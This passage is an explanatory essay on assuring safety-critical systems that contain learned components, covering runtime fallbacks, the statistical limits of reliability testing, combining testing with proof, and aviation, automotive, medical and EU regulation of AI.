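The checker needs accurate information about the machine's state. Suppose a car's camera system reports that a wall 20 metres ahead is 38 metres away. The checker will let the car keep its speed, and the car will crash. If the camera system is a neural network, its reports have no formal specification that a proof could use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) considers complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts still infeasible and recommends runtime assurance alongside testing and partial proofs. An independent sensor, such as a radar that measures distance directly, would make the distance error in this example less dangerous.

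The components can also fail together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the planner and the fallback run on the same computer, an operating system crash disables both.

### When there is no safe fallback

A model that writes proofs, code or designs before anyone uses them doesn't need a fallback. When Lean rejected a lemma in the Fermat project, the agents lost some computing time and tried again. An offline loop can use slow, strict checkers, spend weeks on a difficult part, and end with "unknown" without hurting anyone. Engineers can use learned models this way even for safety-critical products. For example, a model could write the program for a car's brakes, and only a verified version would go into the car.

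Some machines have a fallback that is safe only for a limited time. An insulin pump that stops when its software's output is uncertain protects the patient from low blood sugar, but someone with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. The pump can instead return to a fixed rate set by a doctor. This rate may be wrong after a large meal or during an illness, so a person has to step in if the problem lasts.

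Much clinical advice has neither a safe default nor a complete specification. A program can check that a dose is below the maximum, that the patient has no recorded allergy to the drug, and that the drug does not interact badly with another one, but it can't check whether the diagnosis is right. Giving no advice can also do harm, since a patient with sepsis may die if treatment is delayed. "Go to hospital" is a sensible fallback for sudden chest pain, but a system that gave this advice for every headache would send many people to emergency departments unnecessarily. An automatic check can therefore show only that the advice breaks none of the written rules. A clinician has to judge the rest, and needs enough time and information to disagree.

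### Three billion hours without a failure

A manufacturer that can't prove a controller safe might try to show by testing that the controller is reliable enough. In commercial aviation, the target for the worst failures is "extremely improbable", which means less than about one per billion flight hours.

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that r is below 10⁻⁹, the manufacturer needs a test that a system with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

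e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after T hours without a failure is 3/T. Showing that the rate is at most one failure per billion hours therefore takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to accumulate those hours, and the manufacturer could not change the software during that time.

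Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that two popular shortcuts do not help. One is to extrapolate from the bugs found so far. In one test program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

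The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If shared misunderstandings instead make them fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and a manufacturer that assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Such misunderstandings do occur. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

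Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system gets one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. A flight controller gets ten or more inputs per second, so its testing time isn't reduced this way.

Simulation does not remove the need for real flight hours. If 10,000 computers each simulated flight a thousand times faster than real time, they could complete three billion hours in under two weeks. But the results would apply to real aircraft only if the simulator included the dangerous situations that occur once in a billion hours, at roughly the right frequency, and confirming this would again require billions of real hours.

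Later writers mostly accept the limit on testing but disagree about what to do. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may then miss opportunities to reduce risk. He does not expect quantification to be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

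Littlewood and John Rushby later found a way to combine testing with proof. For example, a reactor might have two separate shutdown systems, either of which is enough to shut it down. The first is complex, and tests suggest that it fails once in every 10,000 uses. The second is simple and has a correctness proof, and experts put the chance that it contains any fault at 1 in 10,000. The reactor can fail to shut down only if the first system fails when needed and the second has a fault. Because the second system either has a fault or doesn't before a shutdown is needed, Littlewood and Rushby show that one can multiply the two probabilities. The risk is at most 1 in 100 million, far lower than testing alone could show.

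The second number is a judgement that no experiment can confirm. It depends on whether the proof has the right specification, whether its model matches the real machine, and whether the proof checker works. Butler and Finelli's argument still partly applies to proof, because proof does not provide a measured failure rate. But proof covers the rare inputs that tests would never reach, and engineers can examine its assumptions one at a time.

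### What regulators accept

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lists the evidence that developers have to produce and does not require a measured failure rate. The list is longer for software whose failure could do more harm. For the most critical software, developers have to trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise it thoroughly. A supplement, DO-333, lets formal proofs replace some of the reviews and tests, but developers still have to run tests on the actual computer.

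These rules allow a model to write software offline. Under DO-178C, a development tool needs its own approval, called qualification, only if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) took a similar position on AI tools in a paper for a September conference. It said tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs, but an organisation that relies on an output without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. It would be hard to call the verification independent if one model wrote the code, the specification and the tests.

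A neural network that runs inside the aircraft does not fit DO-178C because developers cannot trace anything in its source code to a requirement, according to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020). The company proposes surrounding the network with runtime monitors and a safe alternative, in line with an ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which this arrangement kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in the network guiding it.

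A standard for the networks themselves is nearly ready. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been preparing it since 2019 as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

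EASA's rules are at a similar stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and said it expected them to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no human user present, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA's September paper still described the specifications as a proposal.

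The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It builds on one existing standard for faults in electronics and software, and another for systems that work as designed but cannot handle a situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Developers have to present a structured argument, supported by evidence about their data, tests and monitoring, that the AI's remaining errors do not create an unreasonable risk, but they do not have to prove that the network is correct.

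In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges AI in medical devices largely on evidence of how well the device performs its intended task. Under guidance from December 2024, the FDA can also authorise in advance a manufacturer's plan for changing its model, including the tests that each new version must pass. Software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. In effect, the law relies on the doctor to check the exempt software's recommendations, but it sets no limit on how many wrong ones the doctor may accept.

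The EU AI Act requires risk management, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, but it doesn't require proof. These obligations do not apply yet because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to ensure that companies have the necessary technical standards before the obligations begin. In aviation, the act's requirements take effect through EASA's own rules.
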